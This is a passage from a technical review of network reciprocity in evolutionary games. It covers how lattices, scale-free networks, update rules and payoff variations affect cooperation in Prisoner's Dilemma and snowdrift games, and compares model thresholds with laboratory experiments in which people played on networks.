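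EvoLudo demonstrates this with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators. At first the stripe expands and grows branches into the surrounding defectors, and some branches break off. Once the border is irregular, defectors invade the stripe and reduce it to a skeleton.

In their review, *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca and colleagues explain the process through the local share of cooperators. Where that share is above 1 − r, defecting gives a higher payoff and some cooperators switch to it. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, S is below 0 and T is below 1, so cooperating gives a higher payoff only if enough others cooperate, and defectors around a dense cluster of cooperators start to cooperate.

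This accounts for the thin clusters, but it doesn't fully explain why the total falls, since areas with too few cooperators should gain some in the same way. The total falls partly because a cooperator and the defector next to it also play each other. If a share 1 − r of their other neighbours cooperates, both earn the same from those neighbours, but the defector earns T from the game between them and the cooperator only S, a difference of 2r. In a large well-mixed population this one game has a negligible effect on their payoffs, but on the lattice it is one of only eight. Clustering can make up for the difference when r is small, but not when r is large.

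#### The update rule

In 1996 Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli had found the opposite. They put the hawk–dove game, which is equivalent to the snowdrift game, on a lattice where players used the imitate-the-best rule, and found that space favoured doves, the cooperators.

Roca and colleagues reran the Nowak–May game and the snowdrift game with eight neighbours, under both imitate-the-best and the replicator rule. The choice of rule affected the results more than the choice of game. Under imitate-the-best, the lattice raised cooperation in the snowdrift game up to about T = 1.7 and lowered it above that. Under the replicator rule, the switch from raising to lowering cooperation came at about T = 1.15.

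The border comparisons fit the first of these values. With S = 2 − T, as in the snowdrift game, straight borders of cooperators advance up to T = 11/6, or about 1.83, instead of 5/3. Defectors still advance from corners above T = 8/5, because neither the defector's payoff of 5T nor a surrounded cooperator's payoff of 8 depends on S. The change at 1.7 lies between these limits, where each side gains ground in some places.

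Roca and colleagues also object to the idea that the payoffs alone switch the lattice from helping cooperation to hurting it. The Nowak–May game lies exactly on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, and the payoffs change continuously across that border. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, had placed the change from rounded to finger-like clusters there, where cost equals benefit. The scores support Roca and colleagues, because a lone cooperator outscores the defectors around it only if 8S > T, or r < 7/9, and so loses its advantage well before S falls to 0.

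Whether spatial structure inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on T and on how players choose whom to copy. Ispolatov and colleagues still describe this inhibition as a known result, which is too general.

The effect of the lattice almost disappears if players do not imitate each other. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho and colleagues had players choose whichever strategy would have given them a higher payoff against their current neighbours. With eight neighbours, such a player cooperates if fewer than 8(1 − r) of them do, so behaviour changes only when 8(1 − r) crosses an integer. As r changes, cooperation therefore follows the well-mixed level in steps, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

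#### Neighbours who know each other

Roca and colleagues also compared lattices with random graphs on which each player has the same number of neighbours. Again, the lattice changed the results only where many of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. The share of neighbour pairs that are linked, called the clustering coefficient, is 0 on a square lattice with four neighbours, 0.40 on one with six and 0.43 on one with eight. The four-neighbour lattice gave much the same results as its random counterpart over the whole range of S and T, while the other two differed clearly from theirs. Rewiring 1% of the links, which creates shortcuts but leaves most triangles in place, hardly changed the results.

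This resolves a disagreement in earlier work. Cohen and colleagues had found that random networks sustain as much cooperation as lattices, whereas Ifti and colleagues had found that clustering was essential. Cohen's group used lattices with four neighbours per player, and Ifti's group used lattices with eight.

Clustering strengthens the lattice's effect, whether that effect helps or hurts cooperators. So under the replicator rule it raises cooperation in the Stag Hunt and lowers it in the snowdrift game, while under imitate-the-best it raises cooperation in both. The straight-border condition holds for 94% of Stag Hunt games with S above −1 and T above 0, and in the simulations nearly all of these ended in almost full cooperation.

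#### The same question under weak selection

The role of the update rule is also visible in a formula by Ohtsuki and Nowak for random networks with k neighbours per player. Under weak selection, such a network has the same effect as adding an amount Δ to S and subtracting it from T in a well-mixed population. With R = 1 and P = 0, the values are

Pairwise comparison: Δ = (S − T + 1)/(k − 2)

Death–birth: Δ = (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

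Imitation: Δ = [k + 3 + 3(S − T)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]

Pairwise comparison includes the Fermi rule at high noise. Roca and colleagues swap the labels of the last two formulas. With their labels, death–birth updating would give 21% cooperators for four neighbours at T = 5/3 and S = 0, instead of the correct 50%.

In the snowdrift game the share of cooperators becomes 1 − r + Δ. For eight neighbours this gives the following values:

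| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 80% | 20% |
| Pairwise comparison | 90% | 10% |
| Death–birth | 96% | 34% |
| Imitation | 95% | 29% |

Pairwise comparison helps cooperators when r is below 0.5 and hurts them when r is above 0.5, while the other two rules help them in both cases. So a network with no triangles can also raise or lower cooperation in the snowdrift game, depending on the rule.

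### Players with many links

On a lattice, a cooperator can score at most its number of neighbours, which is 4 or 8. This limit does not apply on scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperation dominates on such networks throughout the range they studied, including values of T close to 2. Their networks grew by adding newcomers who linked preferentially to well-connected players.

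Consider a hub with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, at T = 1.5 and S = 0.

| | Score at first | Score once all neighbours copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 25 | 50 |
| Defecting hub | 37.5 | 0 |

Both hubs attract imitators, because an ordinary player with four links scores at most 6. But as neighbours copy them, the defecting hub's score falls sharply and the cooperating hub's score rises. If the two hubs are neighbours, the defecting hub eventually scores less and is likely to copy the cooperating one. An ordinary defector scores at most 4T, so it would need T above 12.5 to outscore the cooperating hub, which now scores 50.

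Santos and colleagues (2006) compared networks in which players had similar numbers of links with networks in which the numbers varied widely. Larger differences favoured cooperation in all the dilemmas they studied. Roca and colleagues found the same for the snowdrift game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt they found that the effect was much more limited and depended on the update rule. Under imitate-the-best, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was highest on random networks with moderate differences, while larger differences reduced cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

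The sign of S explains much of this. A cooperating hub earns something from every link when S is positive, even if most of its neighbours defect, but when S is negative it loses something on each link to a defector, so extra links also multiply its losses. At S = −0.5, the hub in the example starts with a score of 12.5 instead of 25, and its score would be negative if fewer than a third of its neighbours cooperated.

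#### Averaged payoffs

Hubs are influential because payoffs are added up across links. If each player's total is instead divided by its number of links, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate scores 1, whether it has four links or fifty. A defector with three cooperators among its four neighbours scores 3T/4, which is 1.125 at T = 1.5, so it outscores a hub surrounded by cooperators. In general, a defector outscores such a hub when T exceeds the defector's number of neighbours divided by the number that cooperate. The same condition applies on the lattice when a defector competes with a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so averaging removes most of the benefit of hubs.

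Subtracting a fixed amount from the payoff on every link also weakens hubs. On a lattice, subtracting 0.5 lowers every player's total equally, so comparisons between players don't change. On a scale-free network, it takes 2 points from a player with four links and 25 points from a hub with 50. Shifting the payoffs to set P = 0 can therefore change the result on a network with hubs.

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos describe how the network changes the game for the population as a whole. When everyone has a similar number of links, a Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs leads cooperators and defectors to coexist, as in a snowdrift game. Networks with hubs turn it into a coordination problem, in which cooperation spreads once established but can fail before that. This fits the two-hub example, where a cooperating hub becomes strong only after enough neighbours have copied it.

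### Misjudged payoffs

Cooperators can also survive at higher T on an ordinary lattice if players misjudge scores. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2013), in *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas*, used four neighbours, S = 0 and the Fermi rule at K = 0.1. Before each comparison, they multiplied every score by 1 + αχ, where χ is a random number between −1 and 1. At α = 0.5, a true score of 2 could appear as anything from 1 to 3.

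At T = 1.10, cooperators died out when players judged scores exactly. They began to survive at about α = 0.18 and occupied most of the lattice from α = 0.75. The critical temptation rose steadily with α, from slightly more than 1.036 with exact scores to about 1.10 at α = 0.18, which is already above the 1.078 reached on this lattice at the best value of K. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on a triangular lattice, at slightly lower temptations.

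They explain the benefit of errors by saying that defectors exploit cooperators quickly and then run out of victims, while the remaining cooperators form compact clusters. But this also happens with exact scores, and the clusters still die out. Errors more likely help because, like moderate values of K, they weaken small leads much more than large ones. At T = 1.10, a defector with two cooperating neighbours scores 2.2, and a nearby cooperator may score 2. With exact scores, a defector that picks this cooperator copies it 12% of the time. At α = 0.5, it does so about 41% of the time. A defector scoring 1.1 still copies a cooperator scoring 3 almost every time.

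A high K also makes players copy neighbours who earn nothing. But when players misjudge scores, the error is proportional to the score, so a neighbour who scores 0 never looks successful. This may be why cooperation keeps rising with α instead of peaking at a moderate value.

### Games on two layers

In the models so far, players usually copy the same neighbours they play with, and every neighbour is equally likely to be copied. *Coevolution of relationship and interaction in cooperative dynamical multiplex networks* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) separates playing from copying by using two layers, one for lasting relationships and one for games. Players mostly play with their contacts in the relationship layer, with probability p, and sometimes with strangers.

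Each relationship has a weight between 0 and 1, which starts at a random value. The weight rises when both partners cooperate, falls when both defect, and stays the same when only one cooperates. A player picks a contact to copy with a probability proportional to the weight of their relationship. It then applies the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 to

fitness = payoff + m × (sum of relationship weights)

On a square lattice of 2,500 players with S = 0, p = 0.9 and m = 0.5, cooperators made up 77% of players at T = 1.3, 62% at T = 1.5 and 18% at T = 1.7. Without the second layer, cooperators on such a lattice die out just above T = 1.036.

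Games with strangers weaken the effect, because cooperators lose the benefit of meeting mostly each other. At T = 1.5, cooperation fell from 68% at p = 1 to 27% at p = 0.75 and 5% at p = 0.5. Under the stated rule, every pair without a relationship plays with probability 1 − p, so at p = 0.9 each player would have about 250 games with strangers and fewer than four with contacts. The simulations probably used far fewer games with strangers, because clusters would otherwise have had little influence.

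Raising m reduced cooperation on every network Xiong and colleagues tried. They give a good reason for this: a player who has switched to defection keeps the relationships it built while cooperating, so its fitness falls more slowly than its payoff. But the decline contradicts their claim that the extended fitness is partly responsible for the high level of cooperation.

The choice of whom to copy is a more likely cause of the high cooperation. A defector on a straight border has three defecting contacts and one cooperating contact. The weights between defectors fall towards 0, while the weight with the cooperator stays at, say, 0.5. The defector then almost always picks the cooperator, compared with a quarter of the time on an ordinary lattice. That cooperator also has three cooperating contacts, each with weight 1, so it picks the defector only one time in seven. Scores still decide whether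 a player copies the contact it picks, but cooperators now have far more chances to be copied than defectors.

The number of contacts per player also mattered. Cooperation never reached 60% on a honeycomb lattice with three contacts at m = 0.5, but it stayed above 75% on a small-world network with ten, even at T = 2.

### Payoffs that respond to the environment

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, let the payoffs themselves depend on the share of cooperators, x. When everyone cooperates, the environment is intact and the usual payoffs apply. When everyone defects, it is degraded and the payoffs of cooperators and defectors trade places. In between, players receive a weighted average of the two sets. In a well-mixed population, the cooperators' lead is

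(2x − 1)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)]

The second factor is the usual payoff difference between cooperators and defectors, which is always negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first factor is also negative when fewer than half of the players cooperate, so the product is positive and cooperators earn more. The population settles at 50% cooperators even without a lattice.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a square lattice with four neighbours and a Fermi-type rule with little noise, setting R = 3 and S = 1. Full cooperation collapsed at about T = 3, but some cooperators remained at higher values of T. Defecting against a cooperator first becomes attractive at this point, because T equals R. The threshold is therefore not equivalent to a temptation of 3 in the Nowak–May model, where R is 1.

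| Payoffs | Well-mixed population | Lattice |
|---|---|---|
| T = 3.5, P = 0 | 67% or 0%, depending on the start | about 20% or 4% |
| T = 4.5, P = 0 | 50% or 0%, depending on the start | about 15% or 2% |
| T = 4, P = 2 | 50% | about 35% |

Only the last row starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma. The other two start from snowdrift games.

Chen and colleagues conclude that clusters on the lattice prevent defectors from taking over completely. This is true for the snowdrift games that start with few cooperators, although only 2% to 4% of players cooperate in these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators already survive in the well-mixed population, and the lattice reduces their share from 50% to about 35%. The feedback sustains cooperation in this game by reversing the payoffs when cooperators become rare.

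A higher P also helps cooperators in this model, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues found that it harms them when payoffs are fixed. In a degraded environment, a cooperator receives close to P against a defector, and two defectors each receive close to S. Raising P from 0 to 2 therefore turns a loss for rare cooperators into a gain.

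## Experiments with people

The models give every simulated player a rule for revising its strategy, and their thresholds depend on that rule. Several research groups have run the games with people to see which rule they follow. The participants sit at computers, each linked to a few anonymous neighbours. In every round they choose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. In most of these experiments they then see what each neighbour chose and earned, and at the end they receive their own earnings in cash. As a control, the computer moves everyone to a new position before each round, so cooperators cannot stay together. If network reciprocity works among people, they should cooperate more when their neighbours are fixed.

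### Fixed neighbours on a lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, where every player had four neighbours. Neighbours stayed fixed in 15 groups and were reshuffled in the other 10. The payoffs were T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = 0, equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, they give T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. About 70% of players cooperated at first in both treatments. Cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

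This is only weak evidence against network reciprocity, because the models predict little cooperation at these payoffs. The weak-selection rule requires b/c to be greater than the number of neighbours, which is four, and here it is smaller. Under the imitate-the-best rule, a 2×2 block of cooperators could grow only if T were below 2 + 2S, and 2 + 2S is 1 here. A cross of five cooperators could survive, since its centre would earn €1.20 and no defector would earn more than €1.00, but it would break up as soon as the centre tried defecting.

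Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, stayed closer to Nowak and May's model. They placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 Moore lattice without self-interaction. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. S was therefore 0 and T was 10/7, about 1.43, which is well below 8/5. In Segovia-Martin's simulations at T = 1.45, 88% of players cooperated, and every comparison between scores comes out the same at 1.43. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the imitate-the-best rule on their smaller lattice, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on how the simulation started.

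The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours and 58 with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% and fell to around 20% after some 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while the neighbours kept changing, then restarted at 32% when they were fixed again, and fell once more. This result is stronger evidence than the one from the 4 × 4 lattices, because players who copied their best neighbour could have kept cooperation high at these payoffs.

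*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers placed 625 pupils on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. In the rounds that followed, when neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation was low from the start.

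Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues write that simulations predict a high level of cooperation at these payoffs, which is true with eight neighbours but not with four. With four neighbours and T = 1.43, cooperators are a minority on average under imitate-the-best and die out under the Fermi rule. A cooperation level of 30% therefore does not by itself contradict the lattice models.

The uneven network was also a weak test of whether hubs promote cooperation. The screen showed neighbours' earnings rescaled to the viewer's own number of links, to hide how many links each player had. Even a player who strictly imitated higher-earning neighbours would therefore have compared average payoffs per link, which removes most of a hub's advantage.

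### How people revise their choices

Individual choices are more informative than overall levels of cooperation. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, 62% of choices initially matched the imitate-the-best rule, and the share rose over time. With only two options, however, random choices would match the rule half of the time. Grujić and colleagues found that more than 70% of choices matched it, but when they shuffled the players' positions a thousand times while keeping each player's sequence of choices, the shuffled data matched about as often. In the questionnaires, no participant reported copying the best neighbour.

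People also switch when there is nobody to copy. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, when all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%, though the figure for cooperators is based on only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. To reproduce the decline in cooperation, the researchers simulated players who chose at random 76% of the time at first, less often later, and otherwise copied the best neighbour. With so much randomness, fixing the neighbours made little difference.

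Grujić and colleagues found a more regular pattern behind some of this switching, which they call moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. For players who had just defected, cooperating neighbours made little difference to the chance of cooperating next, or slightly lowered it. In the last phase of the experiment, 91 of the 169 students followed this pattern, 69 defected most or all of the time, and nine mostly or always cooperated. A player who had cooperated was more likely than not to continue if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. When 20% of players cooperate and they are scattered at random, about one player in five has at least three cooperating neighbours.

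Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw the same pattern on both of their networks. Their fitted lines for the lattice give the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

| The player's last choice | No neighbour cooperated | All four cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 46% | 58% |
| Defect | 35% | 20% |

The payoff differences that players saw did not predict their choices. Their own last move mattered more than their neighbours' moves, although the table probably exaggerates this. When a player took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, and nine times out of ten it repeated the player's last move. The computer made about 10% of all moves. If the fits include these moves, they add roughly 8 percentage points to the gap between the two rows. Pooling habitual cooperators with habitual defectors widens the gap further.

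Clusters can hardly grow when people choose this way, because a defector surrounded by cooperators is the least likely to cooperate next. One can also work out the level of cooperation from the fitted lines without using the lattice at all. If a share c of players cooperates and everyone's neighbours are a random sample, the share in the next round is

c(0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c)(0.350 − 0.149c)

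This equals c when c is about 0.37, which is close to the pupils' cooperation rate over the whole session but above their final 30%. Clustering would change the result only slightly, because the pupils responded weakly to their neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached the same conclusion with a model based on earlier experiments. In the model, a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperates equally often on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

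Other rules can fit the same data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes the 1,229 pupils as weighing their own gain against a wish to conform. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against strict imitation of the best neighbour, but they do not establish which rule should replace it.

#### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested whether people ignore payoffs altogether. Nine groups of 16 players played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In the other four, they saw only the choices.

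Players who could see earnings responded more strongly to them. According to the fitted model, players level with their neighbours switched about 29% of the time in both treatments. Players trailing by 10 points switched about 44% of the time when earnings were visible and 35% when they were hidden. Players who could not see earnings could not copy the highest earner, yet they also switched more when they were behind, probably because payoff differences reflect what the neighbours chose. A correlation between payoffs and switching, which Traulsen and colleagues had also found, is therefore not enough to show imitation.

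The analysis treats all 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups, so it overstates how certain the results are. But the comparison between treatments is better evidence than a correlation from a single treatment, and it suggests that people give some weight to a neighbour's success. Defectors usually earned more, and the fitted model shows slightly less cooperation when players could see that.

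### Cooperation that lasted

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They arranged players on rings, linking each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, for a total of k = 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

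In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the computer reshuffled them. In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. This experiment covered all nine combinations of b/c = 2, 4 or 6 with k = 2, 4 or 6, and included controls with reshuffled positions for the three combinations in which b/c exceeded k.

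In the second half of the game (the last seven rounds), cooperation levelled off when b/c was greater than k and kept falling otherwise, but the two trends are too uncertain to tell apart. Over the whole game, cooperation clearly fell more slowly when b/c was greater than k, and it was higher in the final round.

Clusters also formed only in these groups. The share of cooperating neighbours was about 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, while the other groups showed no difference. Defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Players surrounded by cooperators switched to defecting 5.1% of the time, against 14.1% when b/c was k or less, so people do not switch spontaneously at a fixed error rate. Rand and colleagues suggest that the high rate in the 4 × 4 experiment may have been a sensible response to unfavourable payoffs.

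### Why the results differ

To compare games that do not reduce to a benefit and a cost, Rand and colleagues use

Q* = (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S)

In the donation game, Q* equals b/c, and the condition becomes Q* > k. The table gives T and S for R = 1 and P = 0, and its "Q* needed" column uses the exact weak-selection formula for the given population size.

| Experiment | k | T | S | Q* | Q* needed | Cooperation |
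|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 students, 4 × 4 lattices | 4 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| 169 students, 13 × 13 lattice | 8 | 1.43 | 0 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell to 20% |
| 625 pupils, 25 × 25 lattice | 4 | 1.43 | 0 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to 30% |
| 144 players, 4 × 4 lattices | 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 5 | 7 | Fell to 30–40% |
| 109 students, rings of about 8 | 2 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
| Online rings of about 24 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 4 | 2.2 | Stable (pooled) |
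| Online rings of about 24 | 2 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 6 | 2.2 | Stable (pooled) |
| Online rings of about 24 | 4 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable (pooled) |

Differences in payoffs explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Most earlier experiments did not meet the condition that the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) exceed the number of neighbours. One of these, *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that cooperation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour. Each player had five neighbours, but Rand and colleagues put the effective b/c at 2.67.

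Grujić and Lenaerts chose b/c = 5 to exceed k = 4. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation, saw 30% to 40%, and concluded that the rule may need revision. But with 16 players the exact threshold is 7, so their experiment did not meet the condition either. They also say that a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues confirmed the rule.

The failure of cooperation on the large Spanish lattice is harder to explain, since its Q* of 5.67 was clearly above the required 4.04. Rand and colleagues object that it was a single run and that school pupils may experiment more than adults. They also discuss an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel in which cooperation failed at b/c = 5 with four neighbours, but the players had to infer the payoffs. These objections are reasonable, but nobody has shown that the pupils' experimenting or the unknown payoffs caused cooperation to fail.

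The networks also differed. Two of the three successful online combinations had only two neighbours per player, as did the Yale experiment. In their analysis of cooperation levels, Rand and colleagues control for b/c but not for k. Having few neighbours may help for a reason unrelated to imitation. Each player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours, so withholding help from a defector also hurts the others. Retaliation is therefore much more targeted on a ring with k = 2, where it affects one other neighbour, than on a Moore lattice, where it affects seven.

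The reshuffled controls cannot separate reciprocity between partners from network reciprocity, because reshuffling both breaks up clusters and ends repeated encounters. Rand and colleagues answer that repetition alone did not sustain cooperation in the earlier experiments. But most of those experiments had lower benefits or more neighbours, both of which also make reciprocity between partners harder.

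They also consider another possible reason for the rule, that people keep cooperating as long as it leaves them no worse off than if everyone defected. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. The Spanish experiments are evidence against this as a full explanation, because cooperation still fell even though, with S = P = 0, a cooperator could never do worse than under universal defection.

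### The threshold in T

These experiments test the update rule directly but hardly test the threshold in T. Each lattice experiment used a single set of payoffs, with T between 1.25 and 1.5. Only the experiment with 169 students combined eight neighbours with S = 0, for which imitate-the-best gives limits on T of 8/5 and 5/3. Paying its defectors 12 cents instead of 10 would have raised T to 1.71, just past the upper limit. A higher T might well have reduced cooperation, but a sudden drop at 5/3 depends on players copying the best scorer however small the lead, and few of the students seem to have done that.
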